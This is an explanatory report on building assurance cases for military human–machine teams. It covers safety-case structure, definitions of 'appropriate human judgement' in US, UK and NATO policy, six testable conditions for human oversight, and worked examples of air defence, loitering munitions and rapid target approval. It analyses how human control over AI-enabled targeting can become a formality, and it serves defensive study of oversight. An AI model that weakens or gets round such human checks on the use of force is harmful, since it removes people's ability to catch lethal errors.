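# Assurance cases for human–machine teams: showing before deployment that people can exercise informed judgement

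## What an assurance case is and what it is asked to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. The best-known kind is the safety case, whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers and regulators use safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices. Defence researchers in Britain and the United States now want to use assurance cases for military systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Unusually, the claim in these cases may concern what the people working with the machine will be able to do, as well as how the machine will behave.

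An assurance case supports a decision about whether to put a system into service. Suppose a headquarters is about to receive software that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve or reject. Someone has to sign for the software before it goes into service. In Britain, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's department-wide directive on AI, sets out who signs at each level of risk. A project with a critical ethical risk goes to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers. A major risk goes to a defence-wide body such as the investment approvals committee, while moderate and minor risks stay with the part of the ministry that owns the project. The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. If one of those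 safeguards is an officer who checks the software's output, whoever signs is relying on the claim that the officer's checks work as intended.

The people involved in approving a system want different things shown first. Engineers want to know that it performs to its specification under realistic conditions. Lawyers want to know that its use will comply with the law of armed conflict and, where the system is a new weapon or means of warfare, that it has passed a legal weapons review. Commanders want grounds for relying on it, since they will answer for the result, and policymakers need a justification they can defend in public. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, objects to calling all of this "trust". He argues that a commander needs enough justified confidence to authorise use, while an operator needs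 to rely on the system to the right degree, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as on test results. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that commanders who lack grounds for relying on even advanced systems will avoid using them, since they remain responsible for how the systems behave.

### The team and the tool

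A human–machine team consists of people and machines that share a task, together with the interface, procedures and training that join them. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish describe teaming as allocating functions between human and AI agents. In the headquarters above, the software might sort imagery and score each candidate target, while the officer compares the score with other reports and decides. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) treats a proper division of tasks as the key to control and adds that the division should be able to change when circumstances demand it.

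The UK Ministry of Defence also counts the people who support, train and maintain the system as part of the team. On that view, an instructor who leaves the software's known weaknesses out of a course has changed the team, even though the code is the same.

Tate's definition of a trustworthy system includes the people who use it. The first two conditions are that the system, when used correctly, dependably does what it should and dependably avoids doing what it should not. The third is that the people it is meant for, when paired with it, will dependably use it correctly, and a machine can fail this condition even if it meets the first two.

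The software in the example is a decision-support system, which analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once a person has activated it. The British directive draws a related distinction between robotic and autonomous systems, which are physical platforms that typically move to achieve an outcome, and digital systems, which process data and pass the output to a person or another system. It acknowledges that the distinction is blurred. For example, a tool that recommends a target to an officer who has three seconds to object is formally decision support, but it operates much like an autonomous weapon.

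Much of the assurance case for an autonomous weapon concerns what the machine will do when nobody intervenes, and how commanders will choose when and where to use it. Decision-support software harms people through a person's decision, so its assurance case has to explain why that person would notice a bad recommendation. Bad recommendations may be hard to notice because errors in digital systems can be subtle. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of credible but incorrect output from generative AI, which may lead an operator into a poor decision.

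The person's decision can also become a formality. The Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction*, a report of a conference session on military AI, includes among the panel's questions how systems meant to support a decision can end up replacing it. An officer whose only information about a target comes from the tool has little basis for disagreeing with it. As a modest check, the British directive says that where software gives advice, the project should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the advice may have.

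### A case in five lines

The parts of the method are easier to see away from warfare. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. Cut down to five lines, a case for the pump might run as follows:

1. **Claim:** The pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. **Context:** "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
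3. **Argument:** The claim holds if the makers have adequately addressed each hazard in the hazard log, namely low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.
4. **Evidence:** For low blood sugar, engineers sent the pump a faulty command 300 times, and every time it stopped before giving too much insulin.
5. **Defeater:** The engineers used new pumps, and a worn valve may not close in time.

The first three lines follow Hawkins. The trials and the objection to them are invented for illustration.

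A claim is a statement that is either true or false. "The makers designed the pump with safety in mind" would be a poor top claim, because it could be true even if the pump killed somebody. Context defines the claim's terms and limits. If a hospital puts the same pump in an ambulance, line 2 no longer describes the situation, so line 1 loses its support. For a human–machine team, the most important context is the operating limits, which are the tasks, places, workload and conditions within which the claim is meant to hold.

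The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence, or smaller claims, to a larger claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that bridges the gap between what we know or assume and the claim under investigation. Line 3 divides one big claim into three smaller ones, which introduces an assumption, something the author takes as true without supporting it in the case. Here the assumption is that the hazard log is complete. If nurses regularly misread the display and nobody has logged the problem, all three smaller claims could be true and the top claim false.

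Evidence can be a test result, a design analysis, a simulation or a record of an expert review. Some of it is about the product and some is about how people made it. The UK government's introductory booklet *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* presents the assurance case as the logical structure that large, complex systems need to organise this evidence.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a hospital's record of an overdose during routine use. An undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the argument. Line 5 is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the trials as evidence that the pump is safe, without giving any reason to think that the pump is dangerous. The case's author can respond by testing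 worn pumps, narrowing the context to pumps below a certain age, or withdrawing the claim.

Real cases are much bigger. Yu and colleagues report that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. This size is one reason engineers draw their arguments as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for assurance cases. A rectangle holds a claim (a "goal" in GSN), a parallelogram holds a reasoning step (a "strategy"), and a circle refers to a piece of evidence (a "solution"). Context goes in a box with rounded ends, and assumptions and justifications go in ovals. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from a claim to its context. A small hollow diamond under a claim or strategy marks a part that the author has not yet developed. In the pump's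 diagram, one rectangle stands at the top, with the parallelogram for line 3 below it and then three more rectangles in a row. The first of the three leads down to a circle for the bench trials. The other two would carry diamonds, because the five lines contain no evidence about high blood sugar or infection. An extension of GSN adds symbols for challenges to an argument and for parts that a challenge has defeated.

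People usually build such a diagram using a six-step method by Tim Kelly, who developed GSN at the University of York. They state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it, set out the basis of that strategy, and break the claim into smaller ones, to which they apply the same steps. The sixth step is to support a claim directly with evidence once it is small enough.

Hawkins also separates the core argument about hazards from arguments about confidence (such as whether the testers were competent and their tools sound) and arguments about operation, and links them at labelled points. This matters for teams because designers can write down what they need from the people who will run the system, and those people can find the claims that depend on them. For example, a designer's argument may depend on an officer having five minutes to examine each recommendation, which only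 a headquarters can ensure.

### Why evidence supports a claim without proving it

The scheme beneath all this comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s set out how people justify conclusions in practical argument. Hawkins lists six elements in Toulmin's account. They fit the low-blood-sugar branch of the pump case like this:

| Toulmin's element | Its role | In the pump case | Nearest part of an assurance case |
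|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts that support the claim | 300 trials, no overdose | Evidence |
| Claim | The conclusion | The makers have adequately addressed the risk of low blood sugar | Claim |
| Warrant | The reason that links data to claim | A pump that stops on the bench will stop on the ward | Argument, often left implicit |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | A study comparing bench and ward conditions | Evidence for confidence in the argument |
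| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim may fail | The valve is worn | Defeater |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "Adequately" | Wording of the claim |

Safety arguments are mostly inductive. Their evidence makes a claim more or less probable, but unlike in a deductive proof, the premises can all be true and the conclusion still false. If the pump in the trials failed once in every 100 faulty commands, and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A clean record is therefore fairly strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a pump that failed once in 1,000 times would produce the same record about 74 per cent of the time. The engineers could lower that chance by running more trials, but more trials of the same sort would not strengthen the warrant, because tests on new pumps don't show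 how worn ones behave.

Toulmin's scheme makes such weak points easier to find because it gives the author a place to write down the warrant and its exceptions. Authors may not use that place, however, and critics of safety cases complain that many presume the system is safe and then look for support. Hawkins insists instead that writing down the top claim means setting out to discover whether it holds.

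### Other documents that an approver may receive

An assurance case draws on the checklists, test reports and risk register that will probably also be in the approver's file, and it may lead to a certificate.

A checklist records that certain things were done, but gives no reason to think they are enough. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's chief AI office and the non-profit MITRE Corporation, describes how defence reviews of performance, safety, security and ethics have traditionally run in isolation, each with its own criteria or checklists. For example, a security team may test a robot's software for familiar vulnerabilities while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot can pass both reviews without anyone considering whether an adversary could make it move dangerously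 by manipulating what its sensors detect. An assurance case with the top claim "the robot will not make dangerous movements" has a place for that risk, although somebody still has to think of it.

A test report shows the approver what happened in the trials, such as the pump stopping 300 times out of 300. Two competent people could agree on every number in the report and still dispute the conclusion that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Tate sees testing as the source of the evidence an assurance argument needs, so the argument should come early enough to guide what the testers measure.

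A risk register lists what might go wrong, usually with a likelihood, severity, owner and mitigation for each entry. The register for a targeting tool might list a wrong recommendation as a risk and the officer's review as its mitigation. Even a complete register can leave out why anyone should expect that review to catch the error. An assurance case would have to include the claim that the review catches such errors, and support it.

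A certificate records a decision that, as Yu and colleagues describe it, involves two parties. The developer prepares the case and reviews it first, and an outside authority then accepts or refuses it. Kapusta and colleagues define the argument and its acceptance separately. "Assurance" is the grounds for sufficient confidence in a system, and a system is "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case for the top claim. An approver can therefore leave a good case unaccepted or accept a bad one. If only the certificate survives, a later commander cannot tell whether the accepted case was good or what conditions the original approver had in mind.

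### From Windscale to artificial intelligence

The safety case grew out of industrial disasters. Hawkins names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Companies were then required to argue explicitly that their systems were safe. A safety case makes the company explain why its particular plant is safe, whereas under prescriptive rules the company complies by following the regulator's process, which everyone hopes will produce a safe plant.

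The explanation proved difficult to write in ordinary prose, where ambiguous wording and cross-references make arguments hard to follow. In the early 1990s, researchers at York began work on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) after finding Toulmin's layout awkward for safety arguments. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis added systematic methods for building and maintaining cases and for reusing parts of arguments. In 2011, a group of industrial and academic users published a common standard.

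York researchers have since extended the method to autonomous systems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of processes for this. SACE covers an autonomous system as a whole. It takes developers through eight phases, from defining the operating context to verification, and produces a safety case to support the decision whether to deploy. AMLAS covers components that engineers train on data instead of programming directly. SOCA applies the assurance-case method to ethical acceptability, with principles that include benefit, harm, fairness and human autonomy. SOCA is the nearest precedent here because it shows that practitioners already build assurance cases whose top-level claim is about something other than safety.

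Large AI models make assurance cases harder to build in other ways. Lee and colleagues point out that classical cases depend on predictable systems, whose specification, boundaries and possible failures engineers know. But developers discover many of a modern model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no settled right answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with people or with older software that was never certified itself. A supplier may also change the model without the owner's control, so that the evidence in the case describes software no longer in use.

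Methods for the human half of the team are less developed. *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, tells developers to consider the handover of control between person and machine, the situational awareness this requires, and training. CRUSER judges that current assurance methods, including the US military's system safety standard, are inadequate for human–machine teams. It also finds no method that links the properties people want from such a system to requirements that engineers can verify. CRUSER's assessment comes from a short problem statement for a research project, and finding a gap helps to justify such a project.

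US policy nevertheless requires that the people in the team be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, quoted in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, 2026). The top claim of an assurance case for the targeting software might therefore be that, within the stated operating limits, officers who use the tool will be able to exercise informed and appropriate judgement about each target it recommends. This claim has the same form as the one about the pump, and it too needs a second line that defines its terms. Until the author defines "informed" and "appropriate", no trial result can count for or against the claim.

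## What informed and appropriate human judgement means

The American requirement comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its first policy statement requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave the people who command and operate them able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The word "informed" appears later, in a rule about the interface. For operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

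That rule concerns the weapon, and an operator could know exactly what a system is doing and how to stop it without knowing that the vehicle on the screen is an ambulance. The directive goes further elsewhere. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that its capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of judgement. The military departments must also certify that operators have trained for it. An assurance case could supply that demonstration, but the directive does not define "judgment" or "appropriate", although its glossary covers "failure", "operator" and "operating state".

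The senior officials' check also covers fewer systems than the policy does. It excludes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and certain defensive systems. The directive itself covers only weapon systems. Software that ranks targets inside a missile's control system is therefore part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the directive may not cover the same software on a headquarters computer that isn't connected to a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers treating the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

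### The official wordings

Other governments use different nouns and adjectives. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, collects several of these phrases. The table adds the American phrase and one from a paper Australia submitted to the 2019 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

| Where it appears | Exact wording | What people are to have |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Judgement, in an amount that depends on context |
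| UK, *Dependable AI in Defence* (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | A view of what the system does |
| UK, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement" | Control, by means that vary |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply" | Judgement, and responsibility for the result |
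| Joint statement by 42 states (2025) | "meaningful human control" | Control above some minimum |
| Australian paper for the UN talks (2019) | "system of control" | Control spread over many people and stages |

Judgement is what a person does in reaching a decision, and control is the power to affect what happens. A person can have one without the other. A sailor with a stop button but no radar picture has some control but almost no information to judge with. An intelligence officer may correctly see that a target is wrong, but has no control over the strike if the warning arrives after it. "Oversight" and "involvement" are weaker terms, because someone can watch a system or take part in its work without being able to change the outcome.

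The adjectives differ too. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, because control that exists only on paper does not count, while the "appropriate" amount depends on the circumstances and may sometimes be very small. Campaigners prefer "meaningful" partly for this reason. Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control. Its 2019 paper instead describes layers of control, from legal review and training through rules of engagement to the strike itself.

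### American policy in October 2026

The American wording dates from 2012, and the Pentagon kept it when it revised the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, noted this in its annotations to the new text. CNAS called the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the UN and thought any change to it would have been very significant.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and by early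 October no public report of a reissued directive had appeared. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though officials may have made changes that have not been made public.

The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It requires AI systems for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it calls for the new directive to ensure that they respect the chain of command. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that competitors pay little regard to it. The nearest substitute is "controllability", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An officer exercising judgement over the use of force should have a chance to prevent a mistaken strike, but a team could meet this definition by noticing the strike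 afterwards and preventing the next one.

The Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document is unclassified but has not been released. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not strictly contradict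 the new chapter, because the official's statement describes present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. In that future, though, the human task would be to interrupt a process already under way, and a person who failed to react would in effect have consented.

Recent policies are pushing the Pentagon to field such systems before anyone has settled the definition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 30 September he began Project Agincourt to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army issued its own guidance the next day, with autonomous fires among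 the systems it wants to field faster by the 2028 fiscal year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had already written to ask how the updated directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those caused by tools that recommend targets. He doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks.

### Five accounts of the idea

Scholars and defence researchers have tried to specify what the official phrases leave out. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) proposed three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible. Horowitz and Scharre also cautioned that a definition tells us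 little about what autonomy changes if it describes a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war. Gunners who fire at map coordinates, for instance, cannot see the target and depend on an observer who can. A usable standard has to allow for information that reaches the decision-maker through other people.

Boardman and Butcher (2019), in *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems and the Challenges of Achieving It*, say that people have control when they can make "timely, informed choices" that influence the system. Choices must be timely because a person can be fully informed but too late to act, and they must influence the system because otherwise the person doesn't control it. This definition is easier to test than the primer's, since an evaluator can measure how long a choice takes and whether the system responds, but it gives less guidance on whether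 the choice was a good one.

Both accounts describe a single standard for all weapons. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the amount of control required should differ with the weapon and its use. Whatever the weapon and its use, the person should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. Control ranges from a person selecting each target, through a person approving or vetoing the machine's choice, to a machine attacking alone. They would start near the human end by default and allow less control only where states have agreed on an exception, most obviously for defence against incoming missiles. This puts the burden of proof, which the American wording assigns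 to no one, on whoever wants less human control.

In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI*, Jovana Davidovic (2023) classifies human involvement by its purpose: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, or institutional stability. An arrangement that serves one purpose may do nothing for another. Suppose an officer has three seconds to veto a strike. This may help accountability by giving a court someone who was formally in charge, but it doesn't make civilians near the target any safer. An assurance case that lists "officer reviews target" as a safeguard should state which purpose the review serves, because each purpose requires different evidence.

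The most recent of the five is also the one that departs furthest from the picture of a person at a screen. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon worries too much about what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to use it, so in his view they are always in control of it. He wants policy to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement, under four headings:

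- **Certification:** The people who plan for and employ these weapons have specific training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** A commander must meet set requirements before using one. If a trained and certified staff has planned a legal engagement, that planning satisfies the judgement required to launch.
- **Restrictions:** Some limits apply generally, for example to types of target. Others depend on the mission, and an employment checklist makes the staff consider them.
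- **Accountability:** Units report and investigate unintended engagements, and the lessons go to designers and trainers as well as users, much as the military already handles aviation accidents.

Deveraux is right that the final seconds before a strike are often the wrong place to look for human judgement, because a person there may only be confirming choices that others made days before. But his claim that people are always in control because they designed and tasked the weapon is too broad, since it would be true of any weapon, however recklessly it was used. The useful part of his framework is the narrower claim that good planning can count as judgement about a later strike. Whether it does depends on what the planners knew and how long that knowledge stayed accurate.

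### Conditions that testers could check

One way to make these accounts testable is to suppose that the machine is wrong. A person's judgement protects people only if a bad recommendation would lead to a different decision from a good one. For that to happen, some sign of the error must reach the person, who must recognise it before the decision is due and be allowed to refuse. The refusal must then stop the attack. Separated out, these requirements give six conditions, which cover the informational parts of Horowitz and Scharre's account and the timing and influence in Boardman and Butcher's.

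| Condition | A test that a team could fail |
|---|---|
| Information | Does the officer receive facts, from somewhere other than the machine, that differ when the machine is wrong? |
| Understanding of the machine's limits | Shown new situations, can the officer predict where the machine will do badly? |
| Time | Do the necessary checks fit into the time available at the highest permitted workload? |
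| Competence | Does the officer decide correctly on cases with known answers, without the machine's help? |
| Authority to refuse | Can the officer refuse without asking anyone, and what happened to those who did so in exercises? |
| A refusal that takes effect | From the moment of refusal, does the attack stop before it causes harm? |

**Information** is always necessary, but one person need not gather all of it. An artillery crew, for example, can rely on an observer. Whoever decides must take in the information, and showing it on a display does not guarantee that. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed it climbing.

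**Understanding the machine's limits** matters to the extent that the person relies on the machine. An officer who can identify a tank through binoculars doesn't need to know how the software reached the same answer, but one who sees only the software's score needs to know, for example, that the software confuses tanks with combine harvesters. Directive 3000.09 already requires training that lets operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy.

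**Time** is also necessary, and the amount needed depends on the task. Four seconds may be enough for a pilot who has watched an aircraft for ten minutes and has one question to answer about it, while four minutes may be too short for an officer who has never seen the target before. The sensible measure is the time a competent person needs for the required checks, compared with the time the operation allows.

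**Competence** is skill at the task the machine assists with, such as reading imagery or estimating civilian harm, and is separate from understanding the machine. People who always work with a tool may lose the ability to work without it, so a qualification earned before the tool arrived is weak evidence of competence two years later. A team can share competence, but the person with the skill must then be able to talk to the person making the decision before it is made.

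**Authority to refuse** is necessary because an approver cannot sign for a system on the assumption that someone will break the rules at the right moment. A soldier without that authority can still disobey, and sometimes should. Formal authority may have little effect if people must explain each refusal in writing but do not have to explain approvals, so the test in the table is what happened to people who refused.

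**A refusal that takes effect** is necessary for control but not for judgement, since the intelligence officer whose message came late still judged well. However, the American phrase is judgement "over the use of force", and it is hard to see what "over" means if the force can no longer be stopped. Readers who prefer the term "meaningful human control" need this condition by definition.

All six conditions have to hold for the same decision. Information that planners had on Monday does not help an operator who could stop the attack on Tuesday unless it reached the operator. Suppose that each condition holds on 95 per cent of occasions. If the failures are independent, all six hold together on about 74 per cent of occasions (0.95⁶). The failures are unlikely to be independent, because a busy night reduces both the time and the information available. Depending on how much they overlap, the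 true figure could be anywhere between 70 and 95 per cent. Separate tests of the six conditions would not show where in that range it lies, so testers have to test whole decisions.

All six together are nearly enough to give people the *ability* to exercise informed judgement, which is what the American policy requires, but they do not ensure that people use it. People with good information and ample time still accept wrong answers from machines, a tendency known as automation bias, and only trials can show how often a given team does so.

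The six conditions are also not enough for *appropriate* judgement. An officer could meet all six and still knowingly order an unlawful attack. An appropriate decision must also comply with the law and the rules of engagement, be made by someone of the right rank, and be made with care proportionate to the harm a mistake would do. Deveraux warns against keeping release authority at needlessly high levels. A general who approves forty strikes from a summary may well meet fewer of the six conditions than a captain who approves two.

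### Three hard cases

The cases below use invented numbers. In each, the person's formal position is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

#### A ship's air defence in automatic mode

A missile flying at 300 metres a second appears 24 kilometres from a warship and will hit in 80 seconds. The ship may need most of that time to fire, check whether the missile was hit, and fire again. When several missiles arrive together, nobody has time to consider each one. The captain has therefore switched the defences to automatic, and the crew can only stop them.

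If the conditions are applied to each missile separately, the time condition is not met. The decision to switch the system to automatic may still meet all six. The captain has had an hour to study the air picture, knows what the system treats as a threat, is free to leave automatic mode off, and can switch it off again once it is on. The captain is judging a class of engagements in a particular place and for a particular period. Most of the accounts can accept that. Deveraux describes missile defence as a generally accepted necessity, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's framework leaves room for it as an exception. The Department of Defense exempts such systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed platform against attacking objects such as missiles, but its general policy on judgement still applies to them.

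The result depends more on the surroundings than on the weapon. Automatic mode is tolerable in open water because there is little there that it could wrongly hit. If the same ship enters a strait beneath an airline route, the captain's study of the air picture no longer covers what may fly into range ten minutes later. The information condition fails, although the equipment and crew are unchanged.

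#### A loitering munition released hours before it strikes

An officer sends a munition to circle over a valley for up to four hours and attack any rocket launcher of a certain type. Under the directive's definitions, the munition is an autonomous weapon, because a type of target is not a "specific target group". If the officer had sent it after one particular column of launchers, it would have counted as semi-autonomous.

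At release, the officer may satisfy every condition. The surveillance is fresh, a lawyer has seen the plan, and the officer can decide not to launch. But the valley will change during the weapon's flight. If civilians have a 5 per cent chance in each hour of coming close to a launcher, the chance that they do so at some point is about 19 per cent over four hours and about 2.5 per cent over half an hour. A shorter flight therefore makes the officer's judgement more likely to remain sound, which is one reason the directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions.

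A radio link changes the case considerably, provided that somebody is watching the valley and has the authority to call off the munition. Without the link, nobody can refuse after release, and the judgement depends entirely on the forecast. On Deveraux's account, a legal plan by a certified staff would supply the judgement required, and his checklist could include the half-hour limit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to select or approve the target unless states had agreed otherwise. The six conditions narrow this disagreement, without settling it, to whether a person can be informed about an event that is still hours away. A person plausibly can be if the munition spends half an hour over an empty valley, but not if it spends four hours over a road that farmers use.

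#### An analyst approving targets in seconds

An analyst has 30 minutes to approve or reject 90 recommended targets, which is 20 seconds for each. Comparing one recommendation with an independent source takes two minutes, so she could check 15 of the 90 if she approved the rest without checking them. If nine recommendations are wrong and she chooses which to check at random, she will check one or two of the nine on average.

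This is the only one of the three cases in which a person approves each target individually. She is "in the loop", rather than "on" or "out of" it, and the directive may not apply to her software if it is separate from any weapon. She has the authority to refuse a target but no grounds for doing so. For most of the list she fails the time condition, and she may also fail the information condition if she sees only the software's score.

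The 20 seconds may be enough if other analysts spent days on each target and she is only confirming that nothing has changed since they finished. The informed judgement is then theirs, and the assurance case has to show that they met the conditions and that she can see what they did. But if the software produced the list that morning and nobody has looked at it, she has no earlier judgement to confirm.

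Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, who says that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". The examples of the ship and the analyst support his point, but they also show why drawing a bigger loop is not enough. Wherever the author of an assurance case locates the judgement, somebody at that point has to know something relevant and be able to act on it.

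### Whether "appropriate" is vague on purpose

Critics have complained about the American wording for years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clarify it. The Arms Control Association made the same complaint about "appropriate levels". A suspicious reader would say the vagueness is deliberate, because an undefined term lets officials support human judgement in diplomatic talks and approve almost any weapon at home. There is some support for this reading, since the Pentagon kept the sentence unchanged when it revised the directive after a decade of criticism. The wording also matters more now, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons.

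In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US delegation called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. The right level could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The three cases support this view. A rule that somebody must approve each target would forbid the ship to defend itself, but the analyst's case would satisfy it.

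That is a good reason for a general policy not to name one level, but it doesn't justify leaving the level out of a particular approval. The officials who verify that a demonstration has shown "appropriate levels" must have some level in mind, and if they do not write it down, nobody can later check whether the evidence reached it. The context line of an assurance case is an obvious place to record it. The department could keep the flexible word "appropriate" in the directive and still require each project to state how much information, time and authority its operators will have, and why that amount suits the task.

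This leaves open who sets the level, and when. If developers choose it after seeing the trial results, they can define twenty seconds as appropriate because their system allows that long. Flexibility is easier to defend if someone independent of the developers fixes the level before the trials begin. A minimum would also help. The time or information required can reasonably vary from a ship to a headquarters, but it is hard to think of a setting where someone exercises judgement over the use of force without any information about what it will hit, or without any chance at any stage to withhold it.

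## Why the whole team must be assured, not the machine and the person separately

An approver might receive test results showing that 90 per cent of a targeting system's recommendations were correct, along with certification that the officers who will use it can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Together, these do not show whether the officers will catch most of the software's mistakes. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a record of a session at a summit in Seoul, observes that many systems depend on people correcting machine errors in this way, and that testers generally do not check whether they do.

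The two reports do not support that conclusion, for these reasons:

1. The claim concerns decisions that officers make while using the machine.
2. The number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on whether the officers go wrong on the same cases as the machine.
3. Separate tests of the officers and the machine do not reveal how far their mistakes overlap.
4. Working with the machine changes what the officers know and do, so their separate results may not carry over.
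5. Evidence for the claim therefore has to come from the officers and the machine working together.

Several of the conditions for informed judgement depend on the person and the machine together. Whether an officer has enough time, for example, depends on how fast the software produces recommendations. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, similarly argues that a trained marine in a sandy desert may get more reliable results from a rifle than a novice in a laboratory, because the marine knows to clear the sand from the breech. Wood concludes that reliability always means reliability for some task in the hands of some user.

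### How errors combine

Suppose a tool recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and officers judging the same targets without the tool get 80 right. If the officers' mistakes are independent of the tool's, they will catch 80 per cent of its errors and approve two wrong targets. But the officers and the tool may both rely on the same old photograph of an arms depot that has since become a shelter. If this kind of thing happens often enough, the officers may catch only 30 per cent of the tool's errors and approve seven wrong targets.

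| Out of 100 recommendations | Unrelated mistakes | Same misleading picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong, officers reject | 8 | 3 |
| Tool wrong, officers approve | 2 | 7 |
| Tool right, officers approve | 72 | 77 |
| Tool right, officers reject | 18 | 13 |
| Correct decisions by officers | 80 | 80 |

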